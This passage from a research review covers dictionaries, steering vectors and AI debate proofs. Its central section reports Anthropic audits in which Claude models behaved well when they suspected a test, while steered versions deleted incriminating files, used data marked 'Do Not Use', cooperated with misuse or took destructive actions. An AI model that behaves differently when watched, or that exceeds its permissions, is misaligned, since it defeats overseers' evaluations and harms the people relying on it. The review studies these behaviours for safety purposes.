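This doubt is more serious for some dictionaries than for others. It barely applies to the headline study, where the 18 minutes included training and the dictionary still cost much less than prompting. It applies only weakly to Jiang and colleagues' method, because one reader model and its dictionary can analyse text from any source, and many users can share the expense. It is strongest for someone studying a new model's own activations, because that model needs its own dictionary, which may be used for only one audit. None of these studies has shown that a dictionary trained for such an audit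 is worth its cost when compared with a good black-box method.

### Whether the distinction came after the results

Peng and colleagues proposed their distinction when many of the results were already known. Movva and colleagues first circulated their headline study in February 2025, and the next month Nanda was already telling Marks that most of the good applications of dictionaries were in hypothesis generation and discovery. A distinction fitted to past results may only describe them, so it has to be judged by whether it holds for later ones.

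In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from a model in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token predictions changed. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects in several directions, while latents involved in copying or following rules had mostly diffuse effects. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret and affect the model's behavior without being a reliable way to steer it. This would explain why dictionaries are better for suggesting concepts than for acting on them.

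Dictionaries can also help when the concept is known in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen made them much better at steering, though still not as good as written instructions. Jiang and colleagues also tested searches for texts with a particular property, where the user types in the concept, and dictionaries mostly matched or beat the alternatives. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the dictionary returned one that kept repeating itself.

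Whether labelled examples exist may be a better dividing line. In the repetitive-loop search, as in the work by Marks and colleagues on removing gender from a profession classifier, the concept was known but there were no labelled examples of it. In a discovery task nobody can have labels, because nobody yet knows what to label. A probe needs labels, so dictionaries compete best where none exist. But language models can now write labels on request, and Jiang and colleagues used one to decide which search results were right. In such cases the dictionary's main advantage is that it is cheaper than having a language model read everything.

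Peng and colleagues have softened their claim. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the 2025 version of their paper under a title that advised using dictionaries "not to act on known concepts". The title of the 2026 version leaves this out, and they now acknowledge increasingly positive results on known concepts, including for unlearning in image models. They also discuss the view that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, so success at discovering unknown ones wouldn't justify more work on dictionaries. They answer that many fields have important questions about unknown concepts. This is a good reason for social scientists to use dictionaries, but it doesn't settle how much effort AI safety researchers should put into them.

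## Controlled tests of steering vectors

A steering vector, unlike a dictionary used for discovery, only has to change the model's behaviour reliably. The first demonstrations mostly reported average effects, which looked good. Later experiments measured the effect on each input, tested vectors on new tasks and applied several at once. Their results were much less consistent.

### Vectors that work backwards on some inputs

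In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to report how much a vector's effect varies from one input to another. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, including one about whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They tested the vectors on the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

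For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the opposite answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it does the opposite. If one question has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average of 1 looks like a modest success, even though the vector pushed the model the wrong way on the second question.

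Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions had them. The answer format explained part of this. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that A and B showed the behaviour equally often, but some vectors still worked better when the intended answer was A, and others when it was B. Most of the variation remained unexplained for many behaviours. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to come mainly from the behaviour or the questions about it.

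The average effects of steering carried over fairly well to prompts with extra instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between effects on the ordinary and altered prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But transfer tended to be worse when the extra text changed how the unsteered model behaved, which is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

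In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at the usual strengths failed to shift the model's output for about a quarter of prompts. Raising the strength to 8 shifted it for almost all of these prompts, but the text often became incoherent or wandered off topic.

### When the training differences agree

A steering vector averages the differences between paired answers, so if those differences point in different directions, it may represent none of them well.

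Suppose a model has two activations, and a researcher makes each vector from four questions. Write $d_j$ for the difference on question $j$ and $v$ for the average. To keep things simple, assume that the model's answer to each question depends only on how far its activations have moved along that question's own difference. Adding $v$ once then covers this share of the distance from the opposite answer to the intended one:

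$$\frac{v \cdot d_j}{d_j \cdot d_j}$$

| Differences | Average | Share of the distance covered | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 80% on every question | 0.89 |
| (3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1), (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | 10% on every question | 0.32 |
| (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 55% on three questions, −35% on the fourth | 0.57 |

In the first row the differences agree, and the vector steers well. In the second row they nearly cancel, so the researcher would need a strength of 10 to cover the whole distance. That means adding (0, 10), a vector more than three times as long as any of the differences, which may move the activations outside the range the model can handle. In the third row the vector works on most questions and reverses one, as in Tan and colleagues' data, and increasing the strength makes the reversal worse.

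The last column is the measure used by Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{d_j \cdot v}{\lVert d_j \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Each term is 1 if a difference points the same way as the vector, 0 if it is perpendicular and −1 if it is opposite. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using 250 questions for each, and tested them on 500 others. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the vector.

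A related measure compares all the activations for the two kinds of answer, without pairing them by question. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and divided the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 4 apart, a spread of 1 gives a ratio of 4 and the groups barely overlap, while a spread of 4 gives a ratio of 1 and they overlap a lot. Behaviours with a higher ratio were also easier to steer.

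Collecting more examples probably wouldn't have helped much. For most behaviours, a vector made from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction in the model's activations. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlations from multiple-choice questions put to one model from 2023. The evidence better supports using agreement as a warning sign, which takes almost no extra work because the researcher has already recorded the activations.

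### Predicting success in advance

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't require making a steering vector. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The check applies this final step to the activations of an earlier layer and counts how often the result is the correct token. If the token is often correct, the concept is already in a form that affects the output directly, and adding a vector at that layer should work.

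Billa tested this on 24 concepts, each with two possible one-token answers, in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The score at a concept's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change steering could produce. The check also helps choose a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a vector from London to Paris applied at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same vector had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the model, where researchers usually steer.

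Billa's linear probe classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing, so the probe would have been a poor guide to where to steer. Researchers can therefore read information at a layer without being able to use it for steering there. Billa suggests that dictionaries may be most useful for steering in such cases, but did not test this.

The high correlations are partly trivial, because concepts that score zero on the check almost never respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models, though it stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three. An earlier comparison of five kinds of task that varied more found no significant correlation, and the strong result appeared only with concepts built to a uniform pattern. There were also failures, such as gender, which scored 0.50 even though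 steering raised the probability of the target word "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the word's starting probability of about 0.4, but that explanation is not very convincing, because the probability could still have risen by 0.6.

Most uses of steering involve long answers. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. Another language model judged whether each answer lacked the concept, included it successfully or no longer addressed the prompt coherently. Answers often lacked the concept at low strengths and became incoherent at high ones, so successes were most common in between. The best strength and the range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts.

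Vectors made from average differences succeeded in only 16–22% of attempts. These attempts seem to include strengths that were far too low or too high, so tuning the strength should raise the success rate. Steering toward formatting concepts, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded in 9–12% of attempts, compared with 20–30% for concepts such as asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona.

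Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the result from the first few tokens of each answer. They generated these tokens with the vector, ran the same tokens through the model without it, and trained a classifier on how the activations differed. On concepts that were not in its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that weights the three outcomes equally and is 1 for perfect predictions. It identified about nine in ten of the incoherent answers but misclassified 20–37% of the successes as steering that was too weak.

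This classifier is mainly useful for choosing a strength, since there is nothing to classify until someone has made the vector and started using it. A search guided by the classifier found a working strength about 98% as often as a search that tried every strength, while generating only 11% as many tokens.

### New tasks and several vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector's layer and strength to express the preference as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent. Another language model scored preference expression and coherence from 0 to 100, and coherence had to score at least 75.

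Vectors for bullet points, a formal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective in both models, while those for rhymes and screenplays were among the ten least effective. The emoji vector worked well in Qwen but not in Llama. The results for bullet points and capitals fit poorly with Fan and colleagues' finding that formatting is the hardest thing to steer, so the type of concept does not yet reliably predict whether steering will work.

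Subbiah and colleagues had tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When they used the same vectors to write summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, but the tweet-like style became stronger. The scoring may explain some of this change, because they used a different judge and scale for the summaries and emails.

They also compared ways of applying two vectors at once, on the original short questions:

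| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Use different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Make lengths equal, then average (layer 16) | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Make lengths equal, then average (layer 20) | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

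With every method, each trait scored lower than when its vector was used alone. Coherence was poor with the first three methods and acceptable when the researchers gave the vectors equal lengths before averaging them. On the summaries and emails, most methods no longer produced the requested traits on balance with four vectors, but text from the equal-length methods became more coherent as the researchers added vectors.

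Geometry explains this pattern. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is (0.5, 0.5), so each trait gets half its usual push and the combined vector has a length of about 0.71. For $n$ perpendicular vectors, each trait gets $1/n$ of its push and the length is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The shorter vector moves the model's activations less, which keeps the text coherent, but the traits weaken faster than the vector shortens. Multiplying the average by $n$ restores every trait but gives the combined vector a length of $\sqrt{n}$, so four traits at full strength would disturb the model twice as much as one. Real vectors overlap, so the numbers will differ, but anyone who combines them still has to retune the strength as they add traits.

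The right strength for a steering vector can also change when a chat model is used as an agent with tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the strength at which a vector had half its full effect. For one vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting, and in Gemma 3 12B it also fell to 62% of the chat value. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9, though the increase is less certain because a stricter analysis could not rule out zero change. A strength tuned in chat may therefore be too high for an agent, or possibly too low in some models. The study covers only six models, and Pinto excluded two of its eight comparisons as unreliable.

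Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering a model towards an unrelated trait can weaken its safety training, although some directions strengthen it.

### Choosing steering for a task

Steering is easiest to justify for a single trait. Subbiah and colleagues' results directly support this, at least for writing style in two fairly small models. The team did not fully tune every combination of vectors, so a better way to combine them may exist.

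The case for requiring a consistent direction is somewhat weaker. Steering tends to be more reliable when the training differences agree, but a firmer test would use that agreement to accept or reject new behaviours and then count the failures avoided. Even a good vector can push some inputs the wrong way, so steering is better suited to research that compares a model's average behaviour with and without a vector than to a product in which every answer matters.

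Researchers don't need an experiment to show that steering is reversible, because the original model returns as soon as they stop adding the vector. Developers can also undo a prompt by deleting the instruction, or a LoRA finetune by detaching the adapter, so reversibility is an advantage only over permanent changes to the model.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest models. In one model family Billa tested, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as the models grew, then levelled off. Billa also cites Anthropic's work on 171 emotion concepts, which found directions that change Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. But steering can keep working in better models and still no longer be needed, as in the Gemini project, where the newer model learned more from its prompt.

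Whether a prompt could do the same job as steering may matter most, but these experiments provide the least evidence on this because they mainly compare steering with no steering. A user could ask for any of Subbiah and colleagues' 36 traits in a prompt, and written instructions beat steering in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Steering therefore makes most sense where an instruction would defeat its own purpose. For example, if researchers want a model to stop noticing that they are testing it, telling it to ignore the test would reveal the test.

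## Steering and dictionaries in audits of released models

Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The model almost never misbehaved when researchers put it in scenarios that tempted it to. But it often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely misbehave when they make such remarks, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's abilities and safety released with it, explains how the researchers used a dictionary and steering to investigate this possibility.

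### How evaluation awareness grew during training

The researchers trained the dictionary on activations from a middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked the latents by how much more active they had become. On two of the four sets of misalignment tests, a latent for fake or suspicious content increased the most in activity. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one set. On ordinary documents, hardly anything changed. Someone still had to read the lists and decide what mattered, because the top tens also included latents for sexual roleplay and for colons in a data format.

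The dictionary wasn't the only sign of a change. The model's remarks about tests had also become more frequent during training. The researchers got a similar result with a method that needs no dictionary and exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions. If $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the two models give a possible next token, the method replaces them with

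$$z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one scores 3. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, the remarks about tests became more frequent and often came earlier. The dictionary added evidence from before the model wrote anything. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the latents on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks could not have caused the rise.

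### Subtracting evaluation awareness

Next, the researchers subtracted directions related to evaluation awareness from the model's activations at every token. They tried ten latents, including the four that had grown during training, and four steering vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. As a control, they also steered with ten random latents.

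The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, scenarios in which an AI agent gets a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence of its misconduct. Two other sets tested whether the model would sabotage research or frame someone for financial crimes.

| Test | Remarked on being tested, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
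| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all fourteen directions greatly reduced the remarks about tests. Google DeepMind's team later reported a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8%, but that was for the most effective directions. Most of the others led to misbehaviour 1–5% of the time or never. The random latents reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour.

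A model that misbehaves on 3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in 100 prompts, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A rise from zero to 1 or 2% could therefore be chance, but a rise to 8% is hard to explain that way. The researchers used only 50 prompts for research sabotage, and a model that misbehaves 6% of the time has about the same chance of showing none in 50, so that increase may not be real.

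Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. At face value, evaluation awareness could account for about three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the honeypots but only a small part of its improvement on the sabotage prompts. Awareness may have mattered so much on the honeypots because they closely resembled scenarios from the model's training.

The researchers also steered the model during 50 audits in which another AI system made up scenarios and graded the model's behaviour. Steering along two directions increased several kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers suppressed the latent for fake content, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that doing so broke the rules. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

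Even with steering, the released model never did worse on these tests than Sonnet 4. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stressed that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model. The blogger thezvi reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, arguing that awareness of being tested couldn't be the main explanation for the model's improvement, because it had also improved on tests that gave it too little context to distinguish them from real use.

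### Why the researchers didn't use a prompt or retrain the model

An instruction to treat a scenario as real could reveal that it is a test. Retraining the model to stop mentioning tests could teach it to recognise them without saying so, and would produce a different model from the one Anthropic planned to release. Excluding every answer that mentioned a test would have removed most of the honeypot results, and the model might still have recognised the tests in the remaining answers without mentioning them.

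More realistic tests would be better than any of these, and Anthropic called for them in the same report, but they take time to build and may not be available when a model is ready. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that followed, because the model had recognised the scenarios so often. Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had remarked on tests so often that the group expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

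Steering was therefore a sensible choice, though the experiment did not compare it with prompting or retraining the model. Its uneven effect on individual inputs mattered little because the researchers only wanted to know how often the model misbehaved overall.

### Whether the steered model behaves like the real one

In one honeypot, the steered model finished its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should. Anthropic noted that this is unusual, because an unsteered model that misbehaves in these scenarios normally reasons about it first. Steering may have removed the suspicion that had kept the model from misbehaving, or it may just have made the model worse at reasoning.

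The random latents partly address this worry, because they had the same length as the latents linked to awareness and caused no misbehaviour. But the steering vectors made from prompts had other lengths, so the random latents are a fair control only for the latents linked to awareness. A direction might also combine evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics. Anthropic thought this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activated the latents had much to do with good or bad behaviour.

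The researchers also looked for the same relationship without steering. They collected 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot, which gave misaligned answers more often than the final model, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four latents predicted which answers were misaligned a little better than chance. So awareness probably affects behaviour under normal conditions, but it explains little of why answers differ.

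### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, on Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes better controls, made from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. This time all four directions linked to awareness were steering vectors, and the researchers did not steer with any latents.

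Only the vector that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. In the automated audits, steering with it made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. The model then misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on tests of sabotage, framing and blackmail. The researchers also checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on questions about laboratory biology, which could hide a dangerous ability. Its scores did not change significantly when they suppressed evaluation awareness or the tendency to refuse.

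These null results are weaker than they look, because steering did not remove all of the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers checked this with an activation oracle, a copy of the model finetuned to describe activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each answer to the blackmail test and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but this measure of unspoken awareness remained fairly high.

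The measure may be too sensitive. If the oracle mentions a test by mistake on 2% of tokens, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 tokens is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Still, the UK AI Security Institute also found that a model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it can recognize a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of the institute's interactions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11.4%. When the institute asked the models which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 62%.

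Anthropic offered two interpretations of the increase in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or it may refuse some harmful requests partly because they look like tests, in which case it would refuse them in real life too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the unsteered model suspects a test when it refuses harmful requests from real users.

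When Anthropic again suppressed evaluation awareness, this time in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, alignment declined somewhat. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Opus 4.8 remarked on tests more often than the models just before it. Anthropic also steered Claude Mythos Preview, another model from April 2026, towards positive emotions. This made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, as akulakov recounts in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*.

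### Dictionaries as monitors and sources of leads

By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was using dictionaries mainly to monitor the model and explain odd behaviour. The researchers listed concepts in advance, such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find latents for them. They tracked these latents on a sample of training transcripts and had Claude sort through the suspicious transcripts. One group of latents for evaluation awareness was active for a genuine reason on about 1 in 1,000 transcripts. These transcripts led the researchers to kinds of training task that triggered evaluation awareness, including problems the model could not solve.

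According to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview in much the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that interpretability tools detected features for concealment and manipulation in incidents where early versions of the model acted without authorisation.

Monitoring looks for concepts that are already known, and linear probes have usually beaten dictionaries at such tasks. Anthropic could have used its contrasting texts to train probes, but it reported no comparison between the two methods. One practical advantage of a dictionary for monitoring is that researchers can add a concept to the list later without training anything new.

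Dictionaries also suggested explanations that nobody had listed in advance. In one test, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Latents for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model had meant to deceive. They traced how the latents had influenced one another and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, then reported that figure in place of the tool's. The deception latents became active only after it had written the number. The suspicion of deception was therefore wrong, but investigating it led the researchers to the cause, much as Peng and colleagues would expect of a discovery task.

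Activation oracles are now an alternative to steering and dictionaries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. An oracle indicated that the model had guessed the user's native language well before it answered, and in one case a latent for Russia supported this. Anthropic later used written descriptions of activations to trace the cause to training data in which prompts had been translated into English but answers had been left in the original language. When Anthropic tried the oracle on the couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", its description of the activations at the end of the first line also mentioned a rabbit.

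Anthropic used both oracles and dictionaries on Opus 4.6, often checking one against the other, so oracles have not replaced dictionaries. An oracle's descriptions are easier to read than a list of latents, but they can be fabricated, whereas a latent is either active or not. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again relied on interpretability, this time to judge whether the model knew that some of its reckless actions were wrong, and concluded that it did.

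### A regular use at one company

All of these cases come from Anthropic, which chose the experiments, ran them and decided what to publish. Successful analyses are more likely to reach a system card than unsuccessful ones, so readers can't tell from the cards how often the methods fail. The auditing game had a known answer, but nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved if it had believed the honeypots were real, so nobody can say how close the steered model came to that rate. These audits also haven't removed the doubt about how models will act in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

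Even so, steering still seems useful for suppressing evaluation awareness. Anthropic has used it this way on at least four models, each time for the same reason, and the obvious alternatives either take much longer or risk defeating the purpose. Dictionaries are also used regularly, but it is less clear that they do any part of the job better than another method. Steering vectors made from prompts were enough for the Opus 4.6 experiment, probes might monitor training as well, and oracles can also suggest explanations.

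Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025 still does not look careless, because the first of these audits came six months later and the team had already named auditing as a promising use. Anthropic could answer part of the remaining question with little effort by training probes on the texts it uses to choose latents, running the probes and the latents on the same transcripts, and counting the real problems each detects.

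## What has been proved about debate

Much of the evidence on debate is mathematical. Researchers have proved that honest debaters win under certain conditions, and that there are limits on what debates can achieve. These proofs replace the human judge with something simpler, such as a short computer program, so they apply to real debates only to the extent that human judges behave like that simpler judge.

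### The 2018 theorem

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check the whole range. So the judge asks Alice how many primes there are in each half. Her two answers have to add up to seven, which means at least one is false. She correctly says four for 1–8, but says three for 9–16, where there are only two. Bob points to the second half, and Alice has to divide it again. After four rounds she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't.

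This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues. For numbers up to $2^{100}$, the debate takes about 100 rounds, and the judge does one addition per round and one primality test at the end. The fastest method they knew for counting the primes directly would take about $2^{50}$ steps, more than a quadrillion.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate works for every problem in a large class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question.) A judge working alone in a reasonable time can solve only the problems in a class called P. If one AI system can give the judge an answer to check, that extends to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than either, although nobody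 has proved it. In a debate, Alice can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

where $H$ is the judge's verdict and the $x$'s are the debaters' statements. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for her. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge for which this is true exactly when the correct answer is yes.

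The theorem requires a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to be able to count the primes himself to know which half of the range Alice has lied about. The method also fails for simulations in which each step involves chance, because Alice could pick random outcomes that make every step look plausible but the final result almost impossible. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

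### Obfuscated arguments

The problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 arises when debaters have limited computing power. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for her conclusion to follow. One step is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent Bob can find it, and the judge has time to check only one step. Bob has to guess which step to challenge, so on average he picks the false one once in 1,000 debates and Alice wins the other 999. The judge can't solve this by rejecting long arguments that nobody has refuted, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same.

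Alice doesn't need to know where the error is. Say she claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 1,000 blocks and says of each block that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false, but no known method would let either debater find it quickly on an ordinary computer. A fast test can show Bob that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so he can know that Alice is wrong without being able to say where. On this question he could show the judge the test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut.

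The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor. But the hope behind debate was that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and in this case lying is much easier.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for protocols in which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs far less. In the simplest one, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They treated human judgment as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's question goes to a real person.

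An honest debater can provably win with little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed stays the same however long the task is.

In the 1,000-step argument, this works only if Bob can redo each step himself. The protocol therefore covers only tasks in which obfuscated arguments can't arise, because a person with enough time could check all the written work. It doesn't solve the problem for other tasks. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors called this restriction a key limitation. Their debaters must also accurately predict what people would say about any step.

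A second version of the protocol uses probabilities, since people often disagree. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves one study out because of its methods. She must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins.

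This version needs a further condition, because small errors in many steps can add up to a wrong conclusion. If $p$ is the probability that the whole procedure answers yes, and $p'$ is the probability after people's answers have shifted slightly, then

$$|p - p'| < K \times (\text{largest shift in the probability of any single human answer})$$

The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$. For a task of 10,000 steps, the protocol saves effort only if $K$ is well below 100, since otherwise checking every step would be as easy.

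The fixed number of judgments can still be large. With $K = 1$, the protocol's formula gives $192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100$, or about 20 million judgments of a single step. The constants were probably chosen to make the proof convenient, and a practical version might need far fewer judgments, so the theorem isn't a reliable estimate of how many debate would require in practice.

### Prover-estimator debate

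*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

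Bob no longer has to locate the error. In the 1,000-step argument, he can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps were independent, the probability that they are all true would be only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so he can doubt the conclusion without disputing any particular step. Alice can't easily show that one of his estimates is wrong, because she doesn't know which step is false either.

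But Bob can say the same about a sound argument. If all 1,000 steps are true, each of his estimates is only 0.1 percentage points too low, and showing that would take thousands of checks. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those in which small errors in the estimates can't change the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 1,000 steps is false isn't stable, even when every step is true.

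The guarantee was weaker than the earlier ones in two ways. It held only on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. And although Bob could beat every dishonest strategy, he might need a different and complicated reply to each, an arrangement called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Picking claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of stable problems, with a simpler procedure. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

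In one of their examples, a modelling assumption counts as justified if most published papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of finding a false claim. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could overturn her majority, and his chance may be as low as 2%.

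The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$. To calculate it, Bob gives each of the smaller claims a weight $t_i$ of zero or more:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } B$$

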